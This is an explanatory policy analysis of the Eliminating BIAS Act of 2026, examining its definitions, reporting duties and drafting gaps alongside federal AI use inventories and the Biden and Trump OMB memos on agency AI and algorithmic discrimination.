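# The Eliminating BIAS Act of 2026: a bill to require civil rights offices for AI in US federal agencies

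## The bill in brief and the background it needs

The Eliminating Bias in Algorithmic Systems Act of 2026, or Eliminating BIAS Act, is a bill before the US Congress. It would require every federal agency that uses, funds or oversees consequential algorithms to have a civil rights office with technical experts on its staff. Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts and Representative Summer Lee of Pennsylvania, both Democrats, introduced it on 15 January 2026, as S. 3680 in the Senate and H.R. 7110 in the House. Markey introduced an earlier version in December 2023 that never got out of committee, according to FedScoop's *Lawmakers call for civil rights offices at agencies to combat discrimination*.

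The Senate text, the *Eliminating Bias in Algorithmic Systems Act of 2026* (2026), has three sections, and the third contains all four operative provisions. The head of each covered agency would have to ensure that the agency has a civil rights office employing experts and technologists who focus on bias, discrimination and other harms. Each office would report to the congressional committees that oversee its agency, first within a year of enactment and then every two years. The head of the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division would set up a working group on algorithms and civil rights, with each office as a member. The bill also authorizes funding, without specifying an amount. It creates no new ban on discrimination and no new right to sue.

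### From bill to law, and from law to money

After a member introduces a bill, the House or Senate refers it to a committee that handles its subject. The committee can hold hearings, change the text and vote to send it to the full chamber. It can also do nothing, and most bills never leave committee. A bill that passes one chamber goes to the other. Both must pass identical text before the president signs or vetoes it. A bill lapses if it has not become law by the end of a two-year Congress, which is why Markey had to start again after 2023.

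Markey and Lee introduced the same text in both chambers, so each chamber can start work without waiting for the other. As of September 2026, LegiScan's online record of the bill's progress, *Eliminating Bias in Algorithmic Systems Act of 2026* (2026), listed nothing after the first referrals to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs and the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform.

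Even if signed into law, the bill would not provide any money. An authorization permits Congress to fund a program, sometimes up to a stated ceiling. An appropriation is a separate law, usually yearly, that provides the money, and Congress can appropriate less than it authorized, or nothing. The Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to agencies' computer systems, has had both. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that the fund began in 2017 with an authorization of $250 million and later received $1 billion in appropriations from the American Rescue Plan, the pandemic relief law of 2021. More recently, its authorization lapsed for two months before Congress renewed it.

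The Eliminating BIAS Act authorizes "such sums as may be necessary", which sets no minimum or maximum. If the bill passed and Congress appropriated no money for it, agencies would still have to run these offices and pay the salaries from their existing budgets.

### What civil rights offices do now

The term "civil rights office" loosely covers units that do different jobs. Many handle complaints from the agency's own employees. For example, a worker who believes that a manager denied her a promotion because of her race complains to her agency's equal employment opportunity office. Federal statute requires agencies to have these offices, as a Washington Post story in the Daily Herald noted.

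Other offices focus on outside organizations that receive federal money, such as schools, hospitals and local bodies. For example, anyone who suspects discrimination in an education program may file a complaint with the Education Department's Office for Civil Rights. In a fact sheet quoted in WTOP's *Trump is shifting special ed, civil rights out of Education Department* (2026), the Trump administration promised that this would continue even as other departments take over parts of the work. Higher Ed Dive reported that the office also oversees mediation, writes policy guidance and collects civil rights data.

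A third job is to advise on or investigate how the agency itself treats the public. The Department of Homeland Security's Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties had this role before the job cuts described in LAist's *Homeland Security makes cuts to civil rights and immigration oversight offices*.

An algorithm can cause problems in any of these areas, and a different office would have to notice them in each. The equal employment opportunity office covers software that screens résumés for government jobs. An office that oversees recipients of federal money covers a hospital's algorithm for ranking patients, and an office that oversees the agency's own conduct covers a border agency's face-matching app. An agency that has only an equal employment opportunity office may have nobody assigned to check the last two kinds of algorithm.

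In *Sen. Markey, Rep. Lee Reintroduce Legislation to Mandate Civil Rights Offices* (2026), Markey's office bases its case on the claims that many agencies lack a civil rights office "whose principal mission is to protect vulnerable communities" and that many existing offices are not required to hire experts in algorithmic bias.

The claim about missing offices is plausible if it refers to offices that protect the public, as the sponsors' wording suggests, though Markey's office doesn't name any agency that lacks one or say how many do. The claim looks weak if equal employment opportunity offices also count, because statute requires them, but those offices serve the agency's workforce.

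This has probably become truer since the first version of the bill. Nextgov's *Social Security shutters its civil rights and transformation offices* (2025) reported that the Social Security Administration closed its Office of Civil Rights and Equal Opportunity in February 2025. That office had handled civil rights, employment complaints, harassment prevention and disability services. Seven months later, Bloomberg Government's *Gutting Civil Rights Offices Leaves Federal Workers Few Options* (2025) cited attorneys and former workers who said layoffs had wiped out the equal employment opportunity offices at Social Security, Homeland Security and Health and Human Services. A statutory duty to have these offices evidently did not keep them staffed.

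Other agencies have kept their civil rights offices but lost staff. The Federal Trade Commission cut its equal employment opportunity staff from six to three, according to Capital B. Human Rights Watch's *US Federal Agencies Abandon Civil Rights Duties* (2026) describes much larger losses between January 2025 and spring 2026. The Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, which would convene the bill's working group, lost about 75 percent of its attorneys. The Education Department moved to lay off nearly half its civil rights staff in one day and closed 7 of the office's 12 regional branches. Human Rights Watch is a critic of the administration, but staff losses and office closures are matters of fact. The sponsors' first claim does not mention that an agency can have a civil rights office and still lack the staff to run it.

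Markey's office cites no statute or survey for the claim about technical staff, so it remains the sponsors' assertion. Hiring data offer some indirect support. Brookings found more than 56,000 technical jobs in federal listings from 2016 to March 2026, and slightly over 1,600 of them, just under 3 percent, mentioned AI skills. Since the start of 2025, agencies have posted only 160 listings for full-time jobs that explicitly require AI expertise. These data cover the whole government and do not single out civil rights offices, but AI specialists are so scarce that an office with no obligation to hire one probably has none. The scarcity would also make the bill harder to carry out, since dozens of offices would be recruiting from the same small pool.

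### Algorithmic discrimination

Algorithmic discrimination occurs when an algorithm wholly or partly causes unjustifiably worse treatment or results for a protected group. American law distinguishes two forms of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race or disability. Disparate impact means that a neutral rule or tool harms one group more than others without sufficient justification.

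Suppose an agency uses software to choose among 100 blind and 100 sighted applicants for a job-training course. If the software deducts points from anyone whose file records blindness, that is disparate treatment. Suppose instead that it ignores disability but rewards applicants who complete the online form quickly. Blind applicants take longer because they rely on programs that read the screen aloud, and 20 of them get places, compared with 60 of the sighted applicants. This is disparate impact, unless the agency can show that speed with forms matters for the course and that no fairer test would serve as well. *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, issued by the attorneys general of 14 states, describes disparate impact in much the same way, as unnecessary harm that persists even when less harmful options are available.

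Software can end up with a rule like this without anyone choosing it. If the agency trained its model on records of past students, few of them blind, the model may have picked up a correlation between filling in forms quickly and finishing the course. In the Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024), several federal agencies listed skewed data like this, including data that correlate with protected traits, as one source of discrimination in automated systems. They also pointed to models so opaque that even the developer may be unable to tell whether they are fair, and to developers who misjudge the setting in which people will use their product.

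Software can have discriminatory effects without anyone intending them, so it matters a great deal whether the law covers effects as well as intent. That is now in dispute. The 14 attorneys general accuse the Trump administration of falsely labeling protections against disparate impact as illegal. The bill covers both effects and intent, which is consistent with the attorneys general's position.

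### How much AI federal agencies use

The best available measure is the AI use case inventory, a list that most federal agencies must publish each year and that the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) combines into one file. The 2025 edition, which OMB completed in April 2026, contains 3,611 uses from 56 agencies, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*. Agencies classed 445 of them as high-impact, OMB's category for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. The Department of Veterans Affairs had 215 of those. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a count from OMB's data file, lists the Justice Department next with 114 and Homeland Security third with 55.

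Brookings and AI Analytics both count 41 agencies in the inventory, while Government Executive counts 56. None of them explains the difference. The higher count may include agencies that filed paperwork without listing any individual use, but this is a guess.

The inventory also includes uses that are not yet in operation or have ended. By AI Analytics' count, 1,479 of the uses were still in development or acquisition, 440 were pilots, 1,040 were in full operation, 314 had ended, and 338 had no stage given. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) put the number "deployed or piloted" at 1,818, which matches AI Analytics' figures only if it includes the 338 with no stage given.

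News reports disagree about how much disclosed federal AI use grew in 2025. Government Executive gave an increase of 105 percent over 2024, while FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* gave nearly 70 percent. Both use the same 2025 total but different 2024 totals. OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) listed 1,757 uses from 37 agencies on 17 December 2024, one day after the submission deadline. By 23 January 2025, OMB had raised the total to 2,133 uses from 41 agencies. Growth is 105 percent from the December figure and 69 percent from the January figure, which is the better base because it is more complete.

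Even 69 percent overstates the spread of AI. NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425, but its spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency's use of AI had not changed greatly and that it had begun to report research and development work it previously left out. Without NASA, the government's total rose from 2,115 to 3,186, or about 51 percent. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings analysis, said the overall rise probably came from both better reporting and new uses, as well as from NASA.

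The inventory omits large areas of federal AI. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) exempts the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, along with AI in national security systems and most basic and applied research. Agencies may withhold uses that the law protects from disclosure, but not merely to avoid embarrassment. They may also report in bulk 20 common uses, such as drafting documents or generating code, unless the use is high-impact. Brookings adds that the count does not capture AI brought into agencies by the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting project. A bigger omission for the bill's purposes is algorithms that agencies only fund or regulate. The bill covers these, but the inventory is limited to AI that agencies use or are preparing to use themselves.

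The high-impact figure needs more caution than the total, because each agency decides which of its uses qualify. Health and Human Services reported 447 uses and classed two as high-impact. Agencies across the government marked 110 uses as "presumed" high-impact but then decided they were not. Brookings found that one Justice Department office listed PATTERN, a tool that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, as high-impact, while another office listed what appears to be the same tool as not high-impact. The scope of the category may also be changing. In August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably falls outside it, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). Agencies also revise their entries during the year. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more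 questions than it answers* (2026) reported that in July the department downgraded some high-impact uses, retired four uses and deleted one without explanation.

OMB's form has a field for the demographic variables, if any, that a model explicitly uses as inputs. In the job-training example, agencies' answers would reveal the software that deducts points for blindness but not the software that rewards speed. The form has no field for a system's results by demographic group. For high-impact uses in full operation, agencies must also report on safeguards, including whether they monitor for harm to civil rights, but Brookings found that more than 85 percent of the entries for these uses lacked some of the required information.

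## What the bill would require, clause by clause

The bill's definitions determine which agencies need an office, which algorithms it covers and which kinds of unfairness count. Most of the wording comes from two earlier versions, the Senate's *Eliminating Bias in Algorithmic Systems Act of 2023* and the House's *Eliminating Bias in Algorithmic Systems Act of 2024*, which differ only in the year in the title. The sponsors made a few changes for 2026, one of which affects what the offices' experts would work on.

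### Which agencies need an office

S. 3680 uses the definition of "agency" in section 3502 of title 44 of the US Code. The Social Security Administration's *Title 44 United States Code* reproduces the 2010 text of that definition, which covers executive departments, military departments, government corporations, independent regulatory agencies and any other establishment in the executive branch, including the Executive Office of the President. It does not cover Congress or the courts because they belong to other branches. It also excludes the Federal Election Commission, the Government Accountability Office, the District of Columbia's government and those of US territories, and facilities that the government owns but contractors run, such as defense laboratories.

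Some of these exclusions matter less because the bill also covers agencies that fund an algorithm. If the District of Columbia used a federal housing grant to buy software that screens tenants, the District would not need an office, but the federal department that paid for the software would. Excluding the Federal Election Commission leaves a clearer gap, since it could use an algorithm to choose which campaigns to audit and still not need an office.

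The bill would cover the Defense Department and, separately, the Army, the Navy and the Air Force, which the U.S. Code lists as military departments, so the Pentagon would need at least four offices. OMB uses the same definition of "agency" for its AI inventory but exempts defense and intelligence agencies. The bill does not exempt them, so its reports would cover algorithms that the inventory leaves out. It also has no provision for classified reports, which these agencies would presumably need.

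The bill also covers independent regulators. *Independent Regulatory Agency*, a glossary entry from NIST, the government's standards institute, gives an older version of the statutory list, which includes the Federal Trade Commission, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

It is less clear whether bureaus inside departments would need their own offices. The Internal Revenue Service is part of the Treasury, and Immigration and Customs Enforcement is part of Homeland Security, but the general definition does not mention bureaus. OMB's inventory form has one field for the agency and another for the "Bureau/Component", which suggests that a bureau is only a part of an agency. If so, a single office at the Treasury would satisfy the bill for the IRS as well. But a bureau as large as the IRS is arguably an "establishment in the executive branch" itself. Departments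 would probably prefer the cheaper option of a single office, and their experts could then end up far from the people who run the algorithms.

An agency that meets this definition becomes a covered agency if it uses, funds, procures or helps develop a covered algorithm, or if it oversees, regulates or advises on the development or use of one.

### Which algorithms count

An algorithm must meet two conditions to be covered. One is that it uses machine learning, natural language processing, other AI techniques, or computational techniques "of similar or greater complexity". A computational process derived from one of these also meets this condition.

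The algorithm must also have "the potential to have a material effect" on a program that an agency runs or funds, an economic opportunity that an agency regulates, or rights that an agency protects. The effect can be on access, availability, eligibility, cost, terms, conditions or the program's impact. The bill does not define "material".

The job-training software disadvantages blind applicants by rewarding speed with an online form. If a trained model learned that pattern from past records, the software passes both parts of the test. It would probably still pass if staff turned the model's findings into a simple table of points, because the table derives from the model. But if an official decided to award ten points for speed and a programmer typed in the rule, the software may be too simple to count, even though blind applicants would lose just as many places.

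The consequences part is broader than the test for high-impact AI, which requires an output to be a principal basis for a decision. Under the bill, the algorithm only has to be capable of making a material difference. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, an August 2026 memo from the government's personnel office (OPM), argues that AI output is generally not a principal basis if an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result.

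The bill would probably cover software that ranks job applicants even if an official reviews the rankings. Software that ranks 500 applicants can still affect who gets the job, because few officials will read all 500 files with equal care. A federal job may not be a "program" as the bill uses the term, but the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) protects applicants against discrimination, so the software could affect "rights protected by an agency".

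### The definitions applied to real systems

The US International Trade Commission is a useful example at the low end of AI use. Its *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) lists eleven uses, all involving commercial products, and reports between 1 and 100 users for each. Staff use Microsoft's M365 Copilot for tasks that include sorting incoming email and writing first drafts. Copilot easily meets the technique part of the test, but whether it meets the consequences part depends on the task. Drafting a staff newsletter affects nobody's rights, while a draft analysis in a trade case might influence the outcome, and an email filter could cause staff to miss a message from one of the parties.

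The most sensible reading is that routine drafting does not count. But the "potential" standard is easy to meet, and the bill has no equivalent of OMB's list of common uses that agencies may report in bulk. The commission's lawyers would have to decide whether routine drafting counts, and if no other part of the definition applied, their decision would determine whether the commission needed an office.

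The VA Office of Inspector General (2026) quotes Department of Veterans Affairs guidance warning that generative AI "introduces new risks and unknown consequences" for veterans' privacy and safety. In January 2026 the inspector general also found that the department's health arm had no formal mechanism for tracking those risks, according to Nextgov/FCW's *VA's latest AI inventory includes new suicide, EHR-focused use cases* (2026). The department replied that clinicians use AI only as a support tool and that staff always make the decisions about care. That may be a good reason to worry less, but the bill would still cover these tools, because a summary that omits a drug allergy can affect treatment even when a doctor makes the final decision.

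The bill would probably cover two of the department's benefits tools. Nextgov/FCW's *VA is increasingly looking to AI to enhance claims processing* (2026) describes Automated Decision Support, which uses machine learning to retrieve information for claims. The other tool fills in parts of draft memos about veterans' exposure to toxic chemicals, a job that can take 30 to 60 minutes by hand. The department's spokesman said the memo tool "does not make any decisions about the claims", but a veteran could still lose a benefit if software overlooks a medical record or leaves out an exposure.

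REACH VET is the clearest case. The Department of Veterans Affairs launched this model in April 2017 to identify the 0.1 percent of veterans at highest risk of suicide, so that staff can reach out to them. Government Executive (2025) reported that a department official told a House subcommittee that veterans' care "does not depend only on" the model flagging them. That is a fair point, but the model still affects who gets targeted help, which is all the bill requires.

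A good record on fairness would not exempt the model either, because the bill's test depends on what an algorithm could affect. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients with elevated suicide risk* describes version 2.0, which researchers developed using 650 predictors and data on more than 7 million veterans. The laboratory reports "equitable performance across demographic groups". That result would belong in the civil rights office's report, as a step the department has taken.

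An agency can also be covered without using any such algorithm itself. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks, issued a framework in November 2026 for examining how banks use AI, according to a notice in Crowell & Moring's *EEOC Joins the List of Executive Branch Agencies Launching Initiatives on Artificial Intelligence*. A bank's lending model can affect the cost of a loan, an economic opportunity that the office regulates. That would be enough to make the office a covered agency.

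The words "advises on" extend the requirement to still more agencies. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) recommends improvements to agencies' procedures. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reported that ACUS had identified no use of covered AI, as White House rules then defined it, and did not expect any. But ACUS also publishes recommendations on how other agencies should use AI and runs a roundtable for their officials. If that counts as advising on covered algorithms, as it seems to, this small agency would need its own civil rights office with technical experts. The bill sets no minimum agency size and gives agencies no option to share an office.

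### The sixteen protected characteristics

The 2026 bill lists these traits, whether a person has them or others only perceive them:

1. Race
2. Color
3. Ethnicity
4. National origin, nationality or immigration status
5. Religion
6. Sex, including pregnancy, sexual orientation, gender identity and intersex traits
7. Disability
8. Limited English proficiency
9. Biometric information
10. Familial or marital status
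11. Source of income
12. Income level, apart from the ability to pay for a specific good or service on offer
13. Age
14. Veteran status
15. Genetic information or medical conditions
16. Any other classification that federal law protects

The bill covers perceived traits, which is useful because algorithms often infer people's traits. If a fraud model wrongly infers from a citizen's surname that they are a foreign national, the harm still relates to a protected characteristic.

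Income level causes a problem because many federal programs exist to sort people by income. If a food-aid program accepts only households below an income limit, software that rejects those above it treats people differently because of their income, as the program's rules require. The exception for ability to pay doesn't clearly help. It fits a landlord who turns away someone who cannot afford the rent, but the food program isn't selling anything.

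This would make the office's report harder to write, because the office must describe risks of "discrimination based on" income level and the bill defines neither "bias" nor "discrimination". The bill would not make the program illegal, because it does not ban discrimination. A sensible office would accept the income limit and look for mistakes in how the software applies it. For example, the software might misread the irregular pay of delivery drivers and reject households that qualify.

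Other programs have the same problem with other traits. Veterans' benefits depend on veteran status, and retirement benefits depend on age. REACH VET uses clinical data to find people who need help. Congress could fix this by adding a sentence that excludes distinctions a program's own statute requires.

### The office

The bill sets no minimum budget for the required office and no qualifications or rank for its director. The phrase "experts and technologists" implies more than one specialist, but not many more. An agency might try to comply by adding a few people to its existing equal employment opportunity office. The bill doesn't clearly rule this out, because it doesn't define "office of civil rights".

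The bill also sets no deadline for creating the office. The duty would begin when the bill became law, but an agency could say for a long time that it was still recruiting. The first report is due within a year, but this doesn't set an indirect deadline for creating the office, because the duty to report falls on the office rather than the agency head. If an agency has no office, its head has failed to meet the office requirement, but nobody at the agency is responsible for sending Congress a report.

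Another drafting problem is that the bill, read literally, would exempt some of the most experienced civil rights offices from reporting. The reporting duty applies to each office "established under subsection (a)", the clause that requires agencies to have one. The Education Department's Office for Civil Rights has existed for decades, so it was not established under this bill and would not have to report. Under the same reading, it would also be left out of the Justice Department's working group.

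A court would probably reject that reading. The office clause requires agencies to "have" an office, so an existing one can satisfy it. Senator Markey's office has also complained that existing offices lack technical experts, which makes little sense unless the sponsors want those offices to take part. Still, the phrase has been in all three versions, and the wording "described in subsection (a)" would remove the doubt.

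### The reports and their calendar

Each office's report to Congress has four required parts:

- **The state of the field:** what covered algorithms exist within the agency's area of responsibility, and the risks they pose to people with protected characteristics.
- **Mitigation:** any relevant steps the agency has taken to reduce those harms.
- **Outreach:** what the agency has done to consult industry, civil rights and consumer groups, academics, technical experts, workers' organizations and the people affected.
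- **Recommendations:** any changes to law or agency practice that the head of the office considers appropriate.

An office could satisfy all four without measuring anything. The bill does not require error rates, results by demographic group, a count of complaints or a list of the agency's algorithms. In the job-training example, the office could write that online forms may disadvantage people with disabilities, mention a meeting with a disability group and recommend further study. Congress would not learn how many blind and sighted applicants got places. The office could choose to include those figures.

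These reports would be due 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 years after enactment, so each agency would submit five in ten years. Government Executive counted 56 agencies in the 2025 inventory. If all of them were covered, Congress would receive 280 reports over the decade. The number could be higher, since the inventory omits the Defense Department, or lower, if some of the 56 have only trivial uses.

An agency could begin using an AI system just after one report and drop it before the next, two years later. Veterans Affairs listed 227 AI uses in its 2024 inventory and marked 72 of them as retired a year later, according to Nextgov/FCW. The office should still mention a retired system if it caused harm, but by then Congress could only ask questions about it.

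### The working group and the money

The Justice Department would have one year to set up the working group of civil rights offices. The group could help a small agency whose two or three specialists have no colleagues to consult, and it could agree on common ways to test software. But the bill gives it no tasks, meeting schedule or duty to publish anything. The first reports are due by the same deadline, so the group might start too late to help with them.

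The funding clause authorizes "such sums as may be necessary," with no end date, for each covered agency rather than specifically for its civil rights office. Each agency would have to estimate its own costs and persuade Congress to pay them, and an agency head who did not want the office could ask for very little.

### What changed between 2023 and 2026

The definitions of agency, covered agency and covered algorithm are unchanged since 2023, as are the clauses on the working group and funding. The only changes are the new list of characteristics and the revised description of harm.

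| Provision | 2023 and 2024 texts | 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Protected characteristics | No list | Sixteen items |
| What the office's experts focus on | Bias, discrimination and other harms "resulting from covered algorithms" | Bias, discrimination and other harms, including those based on a protected characteristic; no mention of covered algorithms |
| Risks, mitigation and recommendations in the report | Bias, discrimination and other harms in general | Bias, discrimination and other harms linked to a protected characteristic |
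| Outreach in the report | Harms "from covered algorithms" | No mention of covered algorithms |

The list gives offices a common starting point. Under the earlier texts, one office might have studied only race and sex while another included language and income. The list also makes it harder for an agency to ignore a trait its leaders consider unimportant.

But the list narrows the reports in another way. Under the 2026 text, the sections on mitigation and recommendations cover only harms linked to a protected characteristic. If benefits software wrongly rejected one in ten eligible applicants, at the same rate in every group, an office could leave that error out of those sections. The 2023 text would have required the report to address it as one of the "other harms."

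The change to the office clause has the opposite effect. Because the harms no longer have to result "from covered algorithms", experts could examine any discrimination at the agency, including decisions a manager makes without software. This could help when people and software make a decision together and nobody can tell which caused the harm, because the experts could start work without first proving that the algorithm was responsible.

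Dropping the 2023 requirement that the experts focus on harms from algorithms could also defeat the bill's purpose. An agency might claim that its statisticians who already analyze ordinary discrimination complaints are the necessary experts. The 2023 wording would have made that claim much harder to defend. The bill still includes the word "technologists", and its official title and section heading still refer to algorithms and AI. A court could use these to interpret an unclear clause, but they are weaker than an explicit requirement.

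The sponsors may not have intended the change. Their January 2026 announcement describes offices "focused on combating AI bias and discrimination", which fits the old wording better than the new. But the same clause appears in a draft on Markey's website, the *Eliminating Bias in Algorithmic Systems Act of 2025* (2025), so it was not a last-minute slip. The new text also keeps "covered algorithms" in three of the report's four parts, which suggests careful drafting, so the change could be either deliberate or a mistake.

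The new office clause also refers to the "effect or tendency" to subject people to bias. This makes it explicit that experts should look at a system's results as well as its designers' intentions. The earlier texts left that to interpretation, and explicit wording matters more now that the federal government and several states disagree about disparate impact.

### Powers the bill leaves out

The civil rights offices could study algorithms and report on them, but the bill would not let them stop an agency from using one. Some agencies already have internal bodies with that power. *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (Ghorakavi, 2025) describes the AI Governance Board at the EEOC. Staff who want to use an AI system must send the board a summary of their testing, along with a detailed impact assessment if the use is high-impact. The board can reject the system if the risks are too great.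 If safeguards later fail, the board works with the system's owner to pause or retire the system. An agency head could give a civil rights office similar powers, but the bill would not require it.

The bill also doesn't give the offices a right to data. To check whether REACH VET is fair, for example, an office would need to compare the model's predictions with what happened to veterans in each group. If the program's managers or an outside supplier refused to share the records, the office would have to ask the agency head to intervene.

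That same agency head, whom the office's director may have to criticize, would control the office's staff and budget. The bill gives the director modest protections. It makes the office, rather than the agency head, responsible for submitting the report, and it lets the director decide which recommendations are appropriate. It does not protect the director from dismissal or require Congress to receive the report unedited.

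The bill also does not require anyone to publish the reports, so publication would depend on the committees, the agency or some other law. Without publication, civil rights groups and the people an algorithm affects might have no way to check what an office had told Congress.

The bill sets no penalty for an agency that misses a deadline, sends an empty report or never creates an office. Congress could hold hearings or withhold money, as it can now. Even if an agency creates an office, that office may not be able to do its work, as the staff cuts at Homeland Security have shown.

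The bill would give people harmed by an algorithm no new right to sue, so they would have to rely on existing law. An advocacy group might try to use general administrative law to force an agency to create its office. The group would first have to show that the missing office had injured it, and because the bill sets no deadline, the agency's delay would be harder to challenge. The sponsors' separate AI Civil Rights Act would regulate companies' algorithms directly, but the Eliminating BIAS Act relies on Congress to act on what the offices report.

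## White House rules on agency AI under Biden and Trump

Federal agencies already have duties concerning discriminatory AI. Most come from executive orders, which are a president's written instructions to agencies, and from memos in which OMB turns those orders into specific requirements. The next president can withdraw both. The Biden administration issued its main memo in March 2024. The Trump administration replaced it in April 2025, keeping most of the procedures but cutting much of the material on discrimination.

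In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, Friedler and Selbst (2025) trace both memos to two acts of Congress as well as to presidential orders. One of the acts, the AI in Government Act of 2020, requires OMB to give agencies guidance that addresses bias and unintended consequences in government AI. A president therefore can't lawfully leave agencies without guidance, but has wide freedom over what it contains. Sorelle Friedler contributed to the Biden memo while working at the White House, so she is hardly neutral about its replacement, but most of the article's evidence is a comparison of two public texts that anyone can check.

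### Biden's orders and the 2024 memo

In October 2022, the White House science office published the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a white paper whose five principles included protection from algorithmic discrimination. Biden's Executive Order 14091, on racial equity, defined algorithmic discrimination in February 2023, and OMB later used that definition. In October 2023, Executive Order 14110 required OMB to set minimum practices for government AI that affects people's rights or safety. These were to include, where appropriate, "assessing and mitigating disparate impacts and algorithmic discrimination".

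Biden's budget director, Shalanda Young, carried out this instruction in memo M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The memo called AI "rights-impacting" if its output served as a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's civil rights, equal opportunities or access to critical services. A second category, "safety-impacting" AI, covered dangers to life, the environment, infrastructure and strategic assets.

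Young gave agencies until 1 December 2024 to adopt minimum practices for both categories or stop using the AI. They had to write an impact assessment, test the system in realistic conditions, have someone outside the development team review it, and train the staff who operated it. For rights-impacting AI, they also had to take four steps on discrimination:

1. Record whether the data contained information about legally protected classes. Agencies were also supposed to check whether the model could use other facts as stand-ins for a protected trait.
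2. Test whether the model performed significantly worse for some demographic groups.
3. Reduce disparities that led to unlawful discrimination or "harmful bias", or that made the government's treatment of people less equitable.
4. Stop using the AI for decisions if they could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination.

In the job-training example, the first step should have led the agency to notice that the time an applicant takes to complete an online form can act as a proxy for blindness. The second step is narrower than a comparison of how many people in each group get a place, because Young's examples of performance were accuracy, precision and reliability. The software would probably still fail it, because it would underrate blind applicants who would have finished the course. The third step would then require a remedy even if the disparity was legal.

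The memo also required agencies to tell a person when AI led to an adverse decision, such as a denial of benefits. Where practicable, they had to offer a human review and let people opt out of the AI. There were exceptions. For example, an agency could delay notice during a criminal investigation, and it did not have to offer an opt-out from software used only to detect fraud.

Civil rights officials had a limited role in this system. Larger agencies had to set up AI governance boards that included officials responsible for civil rights and for equity. Each agency also had to appoint a chief AI officer, who was supposed to work with civil rights officials to identify systems that affected people's rights. But the memo did not require agencies to have a civil rights office or to give an existing one technical staff.

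The memo covered only AI that agencies used themselves. For AI used by companies and other organizations, the administration relied on existing law, and in April 2024 the Justice Department and several other agencies issued their joint statement on how automated systems can discriminate. No statute required these civil rights enforcers to work together on AI, and the next administration had no obligation to continue.

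### The 2025 memo and the meaning of "high-impact"

Trump revoked both of Biden's orders in one of the first executive orders of his second term. On 23 January 2025 he told OMB to revise the Biden memo within 60 days to fit a new policy of sustaining and enhancing "America's global AI dominance". OMB then issued memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). By then, the Biden memo's minimum practices had been in force for only four months.

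The administration's main reason for the change was speed. OMB told agencies to remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements" that held back AI. MeriTalk quoted an April 2025 fact sheet that recast chief AI officers as "change agents and AI advocates". Friedler and Selbst put the old memo at about 14,700 words and the new one at 9,700, and some of the cut text was repetition. Under both memos, however, the same official promotes and polices AI, and the new job description emphasizes promoting it.

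The Trump memo merged Biden's two categories into one, high-impact AI. AI belongs to it if its output serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on any of the following:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs
- access to critical government resources or services
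- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets or resources

The "principal basis" test was already in the Biden memo's definitions, although Brookings describes it as a change from the Biden rules. The Trump memo changed the list of uses that agencies must presume to be covered. Biden's list included AI that would "control or significantly influence" certain decisions. To rebut that presumption, an agency had to show that the AI was not a principal basis for the decision. Under the Trump memo, the presumption applies only if the AI serves as a principal basis.

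OMB also shortened the list. Friedler and Selbst note that it no longer includes election systems or a wide range of uses in education. It also omits decisions about whom to subject to a financial audit and recommendations on child custody. These uses can still be high-impact under the general definition, but an agency no longer has to presume they are.

Agencies can also take a system off the list more easily. Under Biden, only the chief AI officer could decide that a presumed use did not qualify. The officer needed a documented risk assessment and had to report the decision to OMB within 30 days. Now another "appropriate agency official" can make the decision and notify the chief AI officer in writing, and OMB receives the paperwork only if it asks.

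Under a footnote in OMB's official copy, AI can be part of a high-impact process without being high-impact if its output is not a principal basis for the decision. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop that the definition was "extremely narrow". Friedler said in the same article that the wording could confuse some officials and give others a loophole. She thought it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all.

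That would be a clearer test, though it could cover hundreds of minor uses. The current wording is broader than some agencies may assume. Both memos refer to "a" principal basis, not "the" principal basis, so a decision can have more than one. OMB also says that AI can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision. If an official uses both the files and the software's ranking to fill the job-training places, the ranking could still qualify.

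### The seven minimum practices

An agency that uses high-impact AI must follow seven practices:

1. **Testing before use.** The agency tests the system against expected real-world outcomes and plans how to reduce risks. If a supplier won't share its code or data, the agency can send the system test cases and study the answers.
2. **An impact assessment.** This covers the system's purpose, data, costs and possible effects on civil rights. A reviewer who did not help develop the system comments on the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk.
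3. **Monitoring.** Where feasible, staff check for harm that emerges after launch, including possible violations of civil rights law.
4. **Training.** Operators learn to interpret the system's output and manage its risks.
5. **Human oversight.** The level of oversight must suit the use, with a fail-safe where practicable.
6. **Appeals.** People affected by a decision get a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate".
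7. **Feedback.** Users and the public can comment on the system, where appropriate.

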